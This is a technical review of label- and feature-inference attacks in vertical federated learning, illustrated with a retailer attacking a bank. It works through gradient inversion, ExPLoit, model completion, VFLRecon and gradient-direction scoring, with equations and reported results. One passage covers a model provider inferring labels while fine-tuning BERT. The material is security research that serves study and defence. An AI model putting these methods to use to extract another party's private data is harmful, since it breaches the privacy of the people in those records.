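Here is a small case with three classes (repaid on time, repaid late, defaulted) and an embedding of width two. Customer 1 has the embedding (1, 2) and the cut-layer gradient (0.2, −0.5, 0.3). Customer 2 has (3, 1) and (0.3, 0.3, −0.6). The retailer sees the summed gradient of the last layer:

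| Class | Weight on first embedding number | Weight on second embedding number |
|---|---|---|
| repaid on time | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| repaid late | 0.4 | −0.7 |
| defaulted | −1.5 | 0 |

For "repaid late", it writes r₁ + 3r₂ = 0.4 and 2r₁ + r₂ = −0.7, and finds r₁ = −0.5 and r₂ = 0.3. The negative value belongs to customer 1, who therefore repaid late. The "defaulted" row gives 0.3 and −0.6, so customer 2 defaulted.

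### When the batch is larger than the rank

Beyond this limit, infinitely many matrices U fit the last layer's gradient, but most of them are impossible. Liu and colleagues point out that each column of U must sum to zero and have exactly one negative entry, with the others between 0 and 1. If every possible solution has its negative entries in the same places, the retailer can be certain of the labels without knowing the exact values of U.

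This can happen with three customers and an embedding of width two. Suppose the example above has a third customer, who repaid on time and has the embedding (4, 3) and the cut-layer gradient (−0.7, 0.4, 0.3). Because (4, 3) is the sum of the other two embeddings, the retailer can add any three numbers to the cut-layer gradients of both customers 1 and 2, subtract the same numbers from customer 3's, and still match the last layer's gradient exactly. Adding (0.1, 0, −0.1), for example, gives (0.3, −0.5, 0.2), (0.4, 0.3, −0.7) and (−0.8, 0.4, 0.4), which imply the same labels as the true gradients. Adding (−0.25, 0, 0.25) would turn customer 1's gradient into (−0.05, −0.5, 0.55), which is impossible because it has two negative entries. Of the 27 ways to label three customers with three classes, only the true one satisfies all the constraints.

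The more the number of customers exceeds the rank, the less likely such certainty becomes, at least from the last layer alone. But the search uses every parameter in the bottom model, since the gap D covers them all. The formula g = (1/b) Σᵢ Jᵢᵀdᵢ is linear in the unknown cut-layer gradients, so each parameter supplies an equation. The theorem gives a batch size at which the attacker is sure to succeed, but the attacker may still do well with much larger batches.

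### What the experiments found

Liu and colleagues tested the search on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They cut each photograph in half and gave one half to each party. The attacking party had no labels. For this comparison, both parties used ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network. They do not state its embedding width, but the standard design has M = 64.

At that width, the theorem's guarantee covers none of the three reported batch sizes. The table compares the number of unknowns with the number of equations from the last layer. Each photograph has nine unknowns because the ten entries of its cut-layer gradient sum to zero. For the same reason, the last layer supplies only 9 × 64 = 576 independent equations.

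| Batch size | Labels recovered | Wrong labels per batch | Unknowns | Last-layer equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 97.7% | about 3 | 1,152 | 576 |
| 512 | 93.4% | about 34 | 4,608 | 576 |
| 2,048 | 89.3% | about 219 | 18,432 | 576 |

Guessing would recover about 10% of the labels. With a batch of 2,048, there are 32 unknowns for every last-layer equation, so a success rate of 89% would be hard to explain from the last layer alone. The other layers' gradients probably provide the additional information. A standard ResNet-20 has roughly 270,000 parameters, each giving one equation. That is about 15 times the number of unknowns, although many of the equations may be nearly redundant.

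The results still fall short of 100%, probably for several reasons. Similar photographs produce similar derivatives, so swapping their labels changes the gradient very little, and a larger batch contains more such pairs. The search is also not guaranteed to find a perfect match. The guesses pass through a softmax, so D is not a simple bowl-shaped function of them, and small downhill steps can stall too early. Liu and colleagues saw recovery drop when the number of classes became large, which they attribute to the difficulty of the optimisation.

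Even a perfect gradient match can give the wrong label, because the algorithm doesn't force the entries of a label vector to be 0 or 1. Suppose the model gives a customer the probabilities (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and the true label is the second class, "repaid late". The true cut-layer gradient is (0.1, −0.2, 0.1). If the search arrives at p′ = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and y′ = (0.7, 0.3, 0), their difference is also (0.1, −0.2, 0.1), so the gradients match exactly, but the largest entry of y′ is for the first class, "repaid on time".

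The retailer can avoid this error by looking for the negative entry of p′ − y′ instead of the largest entry of y′. It can also attack early in training. If it keeps the entries of y′ non-negative and makes them sum to 1, the error can occur only when the joint model gives the true class a probability above one half, and an untrained model with ten classes gives each class a probability of about one tenth.

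As in logistic regression, the attack needs only one early pass through the data. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, that means 25 searches with batches of 2,048. In later passes, each customer is usually batched with different people, so the retailer could repeat the search and take the most common answer for each customer. Liu and colleagues did not test this, and it would help only if the errors differed between batches.

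They compared the attack with model completion, Fu and colleagues' method, in which the attacker uses a few labelled examples to extend its trained bottom model into a full classifier. With 12 labelled images per class, the stronger version of model completion identified 74.8% of the CIFAR-10 labels. Gradient inversion did better at every batch size without any labelled examples. The two attacks are not entirely equivalent, because model completion can also label customers who were never in the training data.

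### What the attacker has to know

The search works only if the retailer can simulate the bank's side of the calculation. It must know that the loss is cross-entropy and that the top model applies a softmax to a plain sum of the parties' scores. It must also know the number of classes and which customers are in each batch.

Most of the information this attack needs is hard to hide from the retailer. The retailer already knows its batches, and it knows the number of classes because in this design it sends one score per class. Two firms that agree to train a model together would normally also agree on its structure. However, if the bank uses a trained top model and keeps its weights secret, the attack fails in this form, because the cut-layer gradient is no longer p − y.

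The bank can also approximate the softmax, as some encrypted systems approximate the sigmoid in logistic regression. The matrix equation Q = UA would still hold, because the retailer multiplies whatever the bank returns by its own embeddings. But the negative entry would indicate the label less reliably, and an attacker who simulated an exact softmax would be using a different function from the bank's. The attack and proof of Liu and colleagues assume the exact softmax.

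### Later tests

In 2022 Kang and colleagues ran the search on vertical logistic regression, using the credit-card and vehicle data they had also used for residual reconstruction. Without any protection, the search reached an AUC of 68.1 on the credit data and 86.1 on the vehicle data, about 2 and 10 points higher than residual reconstruction, which uses the same batch gradient. One likely reason is that the search builds each residual from a predicted probability and a label, whereas least squares allows residuals of any size. This constraint helps when the equations have many solutions. The search still scored below the simpler method that uses the trained bottom model's predictions.

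*VFLAIR* (Zou, Gu and colleagues, 2024), a software library and benchmark for VFL, has the widest comparison with neural networks. It tests 11 attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and NUS-WIDE, a set of web photographs with text tags, and lists gradient inversion as "batch-level label inference". With a fixed softmax and no defence, gradient inversion was among the four attacks that scored above 0.97, which in its case is the share of labels the attacker identified correctly. Direct label inference, which reads a separate gradient for each sample, was also among the four, so encrypting the individual gradients gave the labels little protection in this test.

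That figure is higher than the 89.3% to 97.7% in the original CIFAR-10 experiment, but the two are hard to compare. The benchmark used ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, with about 11 million parameters, which gave the attacker many more equations. Its training batches held 1,024 samples (2,048 for MNIST), but Zou and colleagues do not give a separate batch size for the attack. They also found that systems were less vulnerable when the top model was trained rather than fixed, and when each party made five local updates between exchanges. Both findings pool all 11 attacks, so they may not hold for gradient inversion.

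*VFLAIR-LLM* (Gu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) applies the attack to language models. In its set-up, a company with private text and labels keeps the first and last layers of a language model, and a model provider runs the large middle part. The provider is the attacker, and it infers the company's labels from the gradients it receives in the first pass through the fine-tuning data. The tasks include judging whether a film review is positive (the SST-2 dataset) and whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable (CoLA), both with BERT, an older and fairly small language model. Gu and colleagues assume that the provider knows the parameters of every layer, including the company's, which makes the attacker unusually strong.

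The results look much weaker than those on images. Gu and colleagues report that, without defenses, four attacks including gradient inversion exceeded 60% accuracy on most tasks, but they show the exact values only in plots. Random guessing scores about 50% on a balanced two-class task.

Their ranking of defences allows a rough estimate of the attacks' accuracy, because its scores combine that accuracy with any loss in the model's own. Under the weakest noise they tried, the scores imply that the study's two label attacks averaged about 65% accuracy on SST-2 and 71% on CoLA, or less if the noise made the model worse. About 70% of the sentences in CoLA's training set are acceptable, so an attacker who always answered "acceptable" would do about as well there. Neither the 60% figure nor this estimate shows that gradient inversion extracts much from a language model, even when the attacker knows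 every parameter.

All three of these follow-up studies share at least one author with the original attack, so none is an independent replication. Jiang and colleagues (2026) still describe gradient inversion as able to infer labels accurately when only batch gradients are visible, citing earlier research. The theorem is easier to trust than the success rates because anyone can check its few lines of algebra. For batches of hundreds or thousands, the evidence for the attack comes from experiments by overlapping teams, mostly with small images.

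## What can an attacker do when the top model is trained and hidden?

The sign test and gradient inversion both require the retailer to know how the bank turns the parties' scores into a prediction. In many systems, the bank trains a neural network, called the top model, to do this, and only the bank sees its weights. The gradients still depend on the labels, but the retailer doesn't know the formula that connects the two.

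### What the hidden weights change

The simplest trained top model is a single table of weights, W. The retailer sends an output u for each customer, the bank computes class scores by multiplying u by W and adding a term from its own features, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities p. By the chain rule, the cut-layer gradient is

d = Wᵀ(p − y)

When the bank only adds up scores, W drops out and d is the residual itself, with one entry per class. Now suppose the retailer sends two numbers per customer and the bank's weights are:

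| Class | Weight on first number | Weight on second number |
|---|---|---|
| repaid on time | 1 | −1 |
| repaid late | 0 | 2 |
| defaulted | −1 | 1 |

If the model predicts the probabilities (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) for a customer, the bank sends back (−1.1, 2.1) if the customer repaid on time, (−0.1, −0.9) if they repaid late and (0.9, 0.1) if they defaulted. The entries no longer correspond to classes, so a retailer who doesn't know W can't tell the label from the position of a negative number. With several layers, W is replaced by a table of derivatives that differs from customer to customer and changes at every training step.

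The gradients also don't show which class is which. If the bank swapped the rows of W for "repaid late" and "defaulted", and swapped those two labels for every customer, the retailer would receive exactly the same gradients. The retailer can therefore, at best, sort customers into groups from gradients alone, and it needs outside information to tell which group defaulted.

The retailer can still use the gradients it receives and its own trained bottom model. At any one step, the bank applies the same weights to every customer, so customers in the same class tend to receive similar gradients. After many label-dependent updates, the retailer's bottom model may also have learned something about the labels. *ExPLoit* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2021) uses the gradients, model completion (Fu and colleagues) uses the trained bottom model, and VFLRecon (Zhu and colleagues) combines both.

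| Attack | What it needs besides the attacker's own features and bottom model | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| ExPLoit | a cut-layer gradient for each customer, and the share of customers in each class | training customers sorted into unnamed groups |
| Model completion | a few labelled customers per class | a label for any customer whose features the attacker holds |
| VFLRecon | a small set of complete records (every party's features and the labels), and the design of the whole model | training customers' labels, or the other party's features |

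### ExPLoit: training a substitute top model

ExPLoit applies to a split network in which the bank contributes only labels. During training, the retailer stores each customer's output uᵢ and the gradient dᵢ that the bank returns. Afterwards it builds a substitute top model with random weights and makes up a label vector for every customer. It passes the stored outputs through the substitute, computes the gradients it would have received, and adjusts the substitute's weights and the made-up labels together until these gradients match the real ones.

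The retailer may still be able to recover the labels, even though it must now guess a whole network as well, because the same network is used for every customer. Each additional customer adds a vector of numbers to match but only one more label to find, while the number of unknown weights stays the same.

Matching gradients can still lead the search to a wrong answer, so Kariyappa and Qureshi minimise a sum of three terms:

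gradient gap + λ₁ · E[H(y′, p′)] / H(P) + λ₂ · KL(P ‖ P′)

The first term is the average distance between simulated and real gradients. In the second term, H(y′, p′) is the cross-entropy between a customer's made-up label y′ and the substitute's prediction p′. It is small only when the label and the prediction both put nearly all their weight on the same class. Dividing by H(P), the entropy of the true class shares P, makes the term comparable between datasets. The third term penalises any difference between P and P′, the class shares among the made-up labels.

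The retailer must also choose λ₁, λ₂ and two learning rates. It has no labels to check its choices against, so it runs the attack 500 times with different settings and keeps the run with the smallest gradient gap.

Kariyappa and Qureshi tested the attack on four image datasets and on Criteo, a log of advertisement clicks in which about 10% led to a purchase. The real top models had two layers. The substitute always had a different design, because Kariyappa and Qureshi assume the retailer doesn't know the real one. They also removed the second and third terms to measure what each contributed. The figures are percentages of training labels in the last round of training.

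| Dataset | Full attack | Without the class-share term | Without the cross-entropy term | Gradient gap only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.82 | 68.29 | 31.43 | 17.95 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 99.84 | 69.78 | 59.31 | 27.83 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 99.96 | 99.28 | 99.35 | 99.84 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 94.38 | 60.78 | 17.04 | 20.38 |
| Criteo (ad clicks) | 99.68 | 99.65 | 99.87 | 97.75 |

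These are clustering accuracies. The researchers match each group to the class that fits it best and then count the correct labels, which requires the true labels. A real attacker would have to work out which class each group represents some other way. This is easy on Criteo, where the small group must be the buyers, and a retailer could identify defaulters in the same way because most borrowers repay. Class shares alone can't identify the groups when the classes are equally common, as in CIFAR-10.

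The attacker also needs the class shares. Kariyappa and Qureshi argue that these are often public, as with advertising conversion rates and disease prevalence. They concede that an attacker who knows nothing about the task would do worse, and the third column of the table shows roughly how much.

It is less clear why Kariyappa and Qureshi's attack works so well. UnSplit, which Erdogan, Küpçü and Çiçek published the same year, also trains a substitute top model, but uses only the gradient gap. Its inventors found it effective only against one-layer top models, and in Kariyappa and Qureshi's tests it identified 11% of the CIFAR-10 labels, about the same as guessing. Kariyappa and Qureshi credit their two extra terms with keeping the search away from bad solutions. But their attack scored 99.84% on CIFAR-10 without either term, so something else must explain the difference on that dataset, perhaps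 the 500 attempts at finding good settings.

The attack works better late in training, because the substitute's weights are fixed while the real top model keeps changing, and those changes are smaller by then. On CIFAR-100 it recovered 31% of labels from the first pass through the data and 94% from the tenth. (The sign test in logistic regression instead works better early in training when the sigmoid is a straight line.) The attack also depends on how much of the network the bank holds. When Kariyappa and Qureshi moved one more block of layers to the bank's side, label recovery on CIFAR-100 fell from 94% to 66%.

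The attack also depends on seeing a separate gradient for each customer. The 2026 comparison by Jiang and colleagues lists it as working on batch gradients, but the 2021 experiments matched individual gradients, so they don't show that the attack would work against a system that encrypts them.

### Model completion: using the trained bottom model

Model completion is an attack that takes place after training and doesn't use the gradients. The retailer completes the network by adding a few new layers with random weights to its trained bottom model, in place of the missing top model. It then trains the result to predict labels, using a handful of customers whose labels it already knows.

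A few dozen labels would normally be far too few to train a neural network, so the retailer uses semi-supervised learning, in which the model assigns provisional labels to the unlabelled customers and then trains on those too. Fu and colleagues used an existing method called MixMatch, and the related MixText for text. The retailer doesn't need to know anything about the bank's top model, which had three or four layers in their tests.

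Fu and colleagues gave the attacker half of each record. They report the attack's accuracy on five datasets, listed here with the joint model's accuracy on new samples. On CIFAR-100, a label counts as found if it is among the attack's five best guesses.

| Dataset | Known labels per class | Training labels found | Labels of new samples found | Joint model on new samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 80.2% | 63.0% | 82.8% |
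| CIFAR-100 (top five) | 4 | 62.7% | 43.2% | 75.1% |
| CINIC-10 (photographs) | 4 | 72.1% | 54.4% | 73.7% |
| Yahoo Answers (questions) | 10 | 63.4% | 63.7% | 71.7% |
| Criteo | 50 | 68.3% | 67.9% | 71.3% |

On the sixth dataset, which contains breast-tissue images, the attack reached an F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) of 0.76, compared with 0.83 for the joint model. On the photographs, the attack does much better on training samples than on new ones, probably because the bottom model has partly memorised them.

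Fu and colleagues tested whether the trained bottom model helps the attacker by repeating the attack on CIFAR-10 with an untrained one. With 10 labelled pictures in total, the attack recovered 65.5% of the training labels using the trained model and 11.6% using the untrained one. With 320, it recovered 85.4% and 32.9%. The attacker's data and learning method were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from what the bottom model learned during joint training.

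In the active version of the attack, the retailer breaks the training rules to find more labels. It enlarges its parameter updates while they keep pointing in the same direction and shrinks them when they oscillate. Its bottom model then learns faster than the bank's, so the top model comes to rely on it more. This raised the share of training labels found on CINIC-10 from 72.1% to 78.2%. The joint model's accuracy hardly changed, so the bank would have had little reason for suspicion.

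The attack is limited by how well the retailer's own features predict the labels. On Criteo, the passive version barely beat guessing when the attacker held an eighth of the features, and it passed 65% once the attacker held over 35% of them. On the breast-tissue images, splitting the data among ten parties cut the active attack's F1 score to 0.64, though Fu and colleagues consider that many parties rare in practice.

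Results from other teams vary widely. Kariyappa and Qureshi ran model completion on CIFAR-10 with four labelled pictures per class, as Fu and colleagues had, and recovered 61% of the labels, even though their attacker held whole pictures. In 2026, Liu, Xu and colleagues also gave the attacker whole pictures and recovered only 30%, but their joint model was only 60% accurate, compared with 83% for Fu and colleagues' model, and the bank held more of the layers. A success rate for model completion on a given dataset is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the quality of the joint model and the position of the cut.

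Whether the attacker can get the labels depends on the task. Fu and colleagues suggest that a company could buy them from its employees. Anyone can label a photograph, but Kariyappa and Qureshi point out that nobody can tell from a user's profile whether an advertisement led to a purchase. A retailer also can't tell from shopping records who defaulted, so it would have to ask its customers. Forty honest answers might be enough, but people who defaulted may be reluctant to admit it.

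### VFLRecon: rehearsing the whole system

The third approach gives the attacker much more. Suppose the retailer somehow has a small set of complete records, with its own features, the bank's features and the labels. Zhu and colleagues call these shadow data. The retailer uses them to play both roles in a private rehearsal:

1. It builds its own version of the entire system, with both bottom models and the top model, and trains it on the shadow data.
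2. At every step of this rehearsal it records what the retailer's side would see for each sample: the cut-layer gradient, the bottom model's outputs before and after the update, its parameters before and after, and the input features. Next to these it writes down the answer, meaning the label or the bank's features.
3. It trains a separate neural network, the reconstruction model, to predict the answer from the other entries.
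4. During the real training it records the same quantities and feeds them to the reconstruction model.

The retailer no longer has to work out how gradients relate to labels, because the reconstruction model learns this from examples. The bottom model's outputs before and after an update carry some of the same information as the gradient, because the direction in which a customer's output moves depends on the gradients of the whole batch, including that customer's own. Zhu and colleagues report that the attack also works when the system encrypts the exchanged values. One pass through the real data is enough to attack every training sample.

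They tested it on six datasets, giving the attacker half of the features. Both bottom models and the top model were small networks with two hidden layers. As a baseline, they trained a model on the same shadow data to predict the answer from the attacker's features, without anything from the joint training. The table gives their results without encryption. The feature errors are mean squared errors, so smaller is better.

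| Dataset | Labels recovered | Baseline | Feature error | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorless Drive (motor signals) | 87% | 62% | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Criteo (ad clicks) | 91% | 55% | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Avazu (ad clicks) | 89% | 63% | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 87% | 62% | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| BHI (breast tissue) | 86% | 72% | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| CelebA (faces) | 90% | 65% | 0.01 | 0.22 |

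The size of a squared error depends on how the features are scaled, so comparing it with the baseline's error is more useful than looking at it alone. The reconstruction errors are between about a twentieth and a third of the baseline's, so the features leak heavily. The reconstructed halves of the face images closely resemble the originals.

The relations between reconstructed features are less accurate. Zhu and colleagues compared correlations among ten of the motor-signal features. Some stayed close to their real values, but one pair's correlation was 0.37 in the real data and 0.85 in the reconstruction, and another's went from −0.39 to 0.10. An attacker studying how the bank's features relate to one another would get inaccurate results.

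A trainable top model cut the sign test's accuracy on the motor signals from 100% to 56%, but VFLRecon's only from 96% to 92%. Because both attacks were tested on the same systems, this is the clearest evidence that an attack that learns the link from examples still works when the top model is hidden. The result comes from a single dataset, though, and the 92% differs from the 86% to 87% reported elsewhere in the paper for the same data. Zhu and colleagues say they adapted the attack for this comparison, which may explain the difference.

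On three of the four two-class datasets, they also compared it with Li and colleagues' method, which separates the classes by the length of each customer's gradient.

| Dataset | Gradient length (no shadow data) | VFLRecon |
|---|---|---|
| Criteo | 88.6% | 91.2% |
| Avazu | 82.6% | 89.5% |
| CelebA | 86.5% | 90.1% |

When there were only two classes and the bank held only labels, a method that used complete records did three to seven percentage points better than one that needs none.

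VFLRecon's results depended heavily on the attacker's share of the features, but changed little with the number of parties (two to four), the batch size (1 to 128) or the training algorithm. With encryption on, accuracy on the motor signals was 91% when the attacker held 75% of the features and 81% when it held 25%. Zhu and colleagues report a further drop of about 57% when the share fell from 25% to 15%.

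### Could an attacker get complete records?

The size of the shadow set is uncertain because Zhu and colleagues give it as 100 complete samples where they present the label results and as 1,000 elsewhere, including in their discussion of the same experiments. Both numbers are very small next to datasets of up to 500,000 records, and Zhu and colleagues call collecting so few samples "practical and straightforward". What each record must contain is a greater obstacle than the number of records.

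They propose that the attacker buy records from the other party, buy them from a data broker, or invent samples and have the finished joint model label them. Buying from the other party would require the bank to sell the data it joined a federated system to protect. A broker might sell incomes but is unlikely to sell the internal scores that a bank feeds into its own model. To invent realistic bank features, the retailer must already know how they are distributed. It may also never see the finished model's predictions, because according to Fu and colleagues that model usually belongs to the party with the labels.

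The retailer could recruit volunteers to share their bank records, but those records must follow the same distribution as the training data. If 5% of borrowers default, 100 typical records would include about five defaulters, and 100 volunteers might include fewer. The retailer must also know the design of the bank's part of the network to rehearse with it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a party who had no say in the design might not know it.

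A party could plausibly hold complete records, for example if two firms swapped a sample in a pilot project before they adopted federated learning. Otherwise, VFLRecon is better read as a measure of how much information the retailer's view contains than as a forecast of what a typical retailer would do.

Model completion needs only labels for its small sample, and Zhu and colleagues didn't run it as a comparison, so their results don't show how much the bank's features add. Their baseline is also hard to reconcile with earlier work. It identified 62% of CIFAR-10 labels from half-pictures after training on at most 1,000 of them. Fu and colleagues' much larger network, which started untrained, identified 33% after training on 320 labelled half-pictures and all the unlabelled ones. The two set-ups must differ in some way that makes the task easier in one of them, so it would be unwise to compare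 their figures directly.

### How much does the bottom model learn about the labels?

Model completion assumes that a trained bottom model arranges customers by label. Liu, Xu and colleagues challenged this assumption in 2026. Part of their evidence is a large gap between the top and bottom models' mutual information with the labels. They also found that a bottom model's mutual information with the labels fell as they added passive parties. Each party then held fewer features, and more of the mapping from features to labels happened in the top model, an effect they call "model compensation".

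They also offer a proof that mutual information with the labels rises from layer to layer. It assumes that anyone who has a layer's output would learn nothing more about the label from the features, which isn't generally true of real networks. A bottom model computes its output from the features, so the output can't contain label information that the features lack, and it usually loses some. Mutual information should therefore stay level or fall within a bottom model. The measured rise probably reflects how easily the estimator could find the label information at each layer. That is still relevant, because an attacker with 40 labels needs information that is easy to find.

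The proof is partly correct, because the top model receives every party's output and so has at least as much information as any single bottom model. This would explain why, on three of the datasets, the measurements jump at the cut layer when there are several passive parties and stay level when there is one.

Their second line of evidence is an experiment they call task reassignment. They kept the data but merged the labels into fewer classes, so that the classes no longer matched the natural groups in the data. On MNIST, for example, the joint model classified digits as odd or even. They trained a new joint model for each task, kept its accuracy close to the original's, and attacked it both with model completion and by clustering the bottom model's outputs. Guessing is more accurate with fewer classes, so they multiplied each attack's accuracy by the ratio of guessing accuracy on the old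 task to guessing accuracy on the new one.

On this scale, model completion fell from 93.9% with the ten digits as labels to 18.7% with odd and even as labels, and clustering fell from 85.5% to 17.0%. Liu, Xu and colleagues conclude that the high accuracy of these attacks is "largely an illusion" and depends on the features happening to match the labels.

Most of that fall comes from the rescaling. Guessing odd or even is right half the time, so an attack that got every label right would score 100 ÷ 50 × 10 = 20% on the paper's scale. A score of 18.7% therefore means that model completion identified 93% of the odd-or-even labels, and 17.0% means that clustering identified 85%. Both are almost the same as on the original task. Odd digits don't look alike, so the clustering result suggests that joint training had arranged the bottom model's outputs by label, which is the opposite of the paper's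 conclusion.

Results on harder images are more mixed. On CIFAR-10, model completion recovered 29.6% of the labels with ten classes, about three times the rate from guessing. When the ten classes were merged into five, it recovered 47% (23.5% on the paper's scale), or 2.4 times the rate from guessing. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, clustering dropped from twice as good as guessing to no better than guessing. So the match between features and labels matters, but the experiment doesn't show that the attacks fail without it.

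It also has to be consistent with Fu and colleagues' comparison of trained and untrained bottom models. The bottom model can contain enough information to be useful even if the gap in mutual information between the top and bottom models is large. An attacker has only the bottom model, so the attack depends on whether a few labels are enough to extract that information. However, Liu, Xu and colleagues found that both attacks weaken as the bank takes over more of the layers.

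The finding applies differently to the three attacks. Model completion depends directly on the bottom model. ExPLoit uses gradients, and Kariyappa and Qureshi say its success doesn't depend on how good the bottom model's outputs are. VFLRecon uses both the bottom model and gradients. Liu, Xu and colleagues didn't test ExPLoit or VFLRecon, but they did try an attack that classifies customers by the direction of their gradients. Its accuracy was very low, even on MNIST with a single passive party, and sometimes worse than guessing. ExPLoit scored nearly perfectly on MNIST by using the gradients in a much more elaborate way, and that result is worth testing independently.

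Jiang and colleagues' 2026 attack depends even more on a match between features and labels. The retailer clusters its customers using only its own features. For every possible assignment of class names to clusters, it uses a simulated model to compute the first gradient that assignment would produce. It then keeps the assignment whose gradient is closest in direction to the real one. On a breast-cancer dataset with a hidden top model, the cosine similarity to the real gradient (1 for the same direction, −1 for the opposite) was 0.87 for the correct assignment and −0.70 for the wrong one.

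This attack needs no labelled customers, and it recovered 83% of labels on the ten MNIST digits. It recovered 94% on a set of loan applicants, but this is less impressive because one class is about ten times as common as the other, so always guessing the larger class would score about 91%. When the attacker held only one of the ten loan features, neither its clusters nor the attack did better than chance.

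The attack also has to work out which class is which, because the gradients don't show this. Jiang and colleagues solve this by assuming that all the top model's initial weights are positive and that the attacker knows it. The usual initialization methods draw weights of both signs, so a bank that uses them would not meet this condition.

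## How does the number of classes change the attacks?

With two classes, such as repaid and defaulted, a single number per customer, the residual, determines the label. A softmax with two outputs adds no information, because its two cut-layer entries sum to zero. With more classes, the retailer has to find which of several entries is negative. Some attacks require a single number per customer, while others work better with more classes.

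### Two classes: the length and direction of a gradient

When the top model h is trained and hidden, the bank sends back d = (p − y)∇h(u) for each customer. Li and colleagues showed that the retailer can separate two classes from these vectors without knowing h.

Their norm scoring method ranks customers by the length of d, which is |p − y| times the length of ∇h(u). The length of ∇h(u) does not depend on the label, and they found that it had a similar distribution in both classes. Differences in the length of d therefore come mostly from the size of the model's error.

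That error is larger for a rare class. Suppose 5% of borrowers default and an early model predicts 5% for everyone. The residual is 0.05 for a customer who repaid and −0.95 for one who defaulted, so defaulters' gradients are about 19 times as long. Li and colleagues also point out that positive cases are often harder to predict. People with no interest in a product never buy it, but interested people buy it only some of the time, so the model's predictions are less confident for buyers. On the Criteo advertising data, norm scoring had an AUC above 0.9 throughout the first 500 training steps.

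If the classes are equally common and the model predicts 50% for everyone, both residuals have size 0.5 and length reveals nothing. Kang and colleagues ran norm scoring on balanced and imbalanced two-class tasks, with features on both sides:

| Dataset | Model | Classes | Norm scoring AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card clients | logistic regression | imbalanced | 96.9 |
| Criteo | neural networks | imbalanced | 99.9 |
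| NUS-WIDE | neural networks | imbalanced | 86.9 |
| Vehicle sensors | logistic regression | balanced | 55.6 |
| NUS-WIDE | neural networks | balanced | 67.7 |
| Breast-tissue scans | neural networks | balanced | 83.3 |

Direction scoring reached an AUC of 100 on all six tasks. It uses the cosine similarity between two customers' gradients, which is

cos(d₁, d₂) = sign(p₁ − y₁) · sign(p₂ − y₂) · cos(∇h(u₁), ∇h(u₂))

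If the last factor is positive, two customers' gradients have positive similarity when the customers are in the same class and negative similarity otherwise. With a one-layer top model, ∇h is the same vector for every customer, so all the gradients lie on one line, and those of the two classes point in opposite directions.

For deeper top models, Li and colleagues observed that the last factor stayed positive throughout training. They attribute this to the activation functions, which never decrease. Such functions don't guarantee a positive factor, since two units can together compute |u|, whose derivative is +1 on one side of zero and −1 on the other. The evidence for deeper models therefore comes from the measurements.

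The retailer still has to work out which group is which. If it knows that defaults are rare, it can label a customer "repaid" when more than half of the other gradients point the same way as that customer's. Li and colleagues made this easier in their tests by giving the attacker the gradient of one customer known to be positive.

Both methods need a separate gradient for each customer, so they don't work on a batch gradient.

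### Direction scoring with more than two classes

Li and colleagues left the case of several classes as an open question. A long gradient shows that the model made a large error, but not which of three or more classes was correct. Direction is more promising because gradients with many entries can form more than two groups, whereas a line has only two directions. *Similarity-based Label Inference Attack against Training and Inference of Split Learning* (2022) describes an attack that clusters customers by the cosine similarity of their gradients, which is higher within a class than between classes.

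He and Chang (2025), in *HASSLE*, worked out when this should hold. For a one-layer top model with a weight vector w꜀ for each class, the cut-layer gradient is the sum of (p꜀ − y꜀)w꜀ over all C classes. An untrained model gives each class a probability of about 1/C, so the true class's vector has a coefficient of about −(1 − 1/C) and every other vector has about 1/C. The true class's vector therefore dominates the gradient.

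If the weight vectors are also equally long and at right angles, the similarity is 1 for two customers in the same class and −1/(C − 1) for two in different classes. The latter is −1 with two classes, −0.11 with ten and −0.01 with a hundred. The gap between same-class and different-class similarity therefore shrinks from 2 to about 1 and then barely changes, so under these assumptions having many classes doesn't stop the method from working.

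A deeper top model makes the attack harder. Its randomly initialised layers scramble the directions at first, but He and Chang found that customers in the same class come to activate similar neurons during training, which restores much of the pattern. Their attacker starts with one known customer from the target class, skips the first pass through the data, and averages each customer's similarity to the known one over several later passes. It then selects the customers with the highest averages.

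On CIFAR-10, at least 99% of the selected photographs belonged to the right class with top models of one to five layers. On CIFAR-100, the share was 100% with up to three layers, 84% with four and 42% with five, compared with 1% for guessing.

These figures are much better than the very low accuracy that Liu, Xu and colleagues reported for classifying customers by gradient direction. The measures differ, which may explain part of the gap. On the image datasets, He and Chang's attacker looked for a single class and selected only a quarter as many samples as that class contains, instead of labelling every sample. It also trained its bottom model on its own unlabelled data before joint training began.

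### Batch gradients: the same limit for any number of classes

If the retailer sees only its batch gradient, the number of classes doesn't change the largest batch it can solve. For a neural bottom model, the matrix equation for the last layer splits into one system of equations per class. These systems share the same known matrix of embeddings, so either all of them have a unique solution or none do.

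The same applies to logistic regression with several classes, where each class has its own weights and its own gradient. The retailer solves one system per class using the same table of features. It can skip one class because each customer's entries sum to zero across the classes.

More classes can help the attack once the batch is too large for a unique solution. If two customers have identical embeddings, the retailer can recover only the sum of their cut-layer gradients. With two classes, a sum of (−0.3, 0.3) could mean that both customers belong to the first class and the model gives that class a probability of 0.85 for each. It could also mean that the customers belong to different classes and the model gives the first class a probability of 0.35 for each.

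With three classes and a model that gives each a probability of one third, two customers from different classes produce a sum such as (−0.33, −0.33, 0.67). Each customer has exactly one negative entry, so the retailer can tell from the two negative sums that one customer belongs to the first class and the other to the second, but not which is which. The retailer can't deduce this with two classes, because the two sums always add to zero and so can't both be negative.

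### What happens as the number of classes grows

Liu, Zou and colleagues measured how the number of classes affects gradient inversion, which searches for labels that reproduce the batch gradient. They drew the classes and samples at random and repeated each setting 30 times. Label recovery rose as they added classes, then fell when the number became large, as with the 81 classes of NUS-WIDE.

The comparison of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 shows the benefit of more classes. Both datasets have images of the same size, and each party again held half of every image.

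| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient inversion, batch of 128 | 97.7% | 99.9% |
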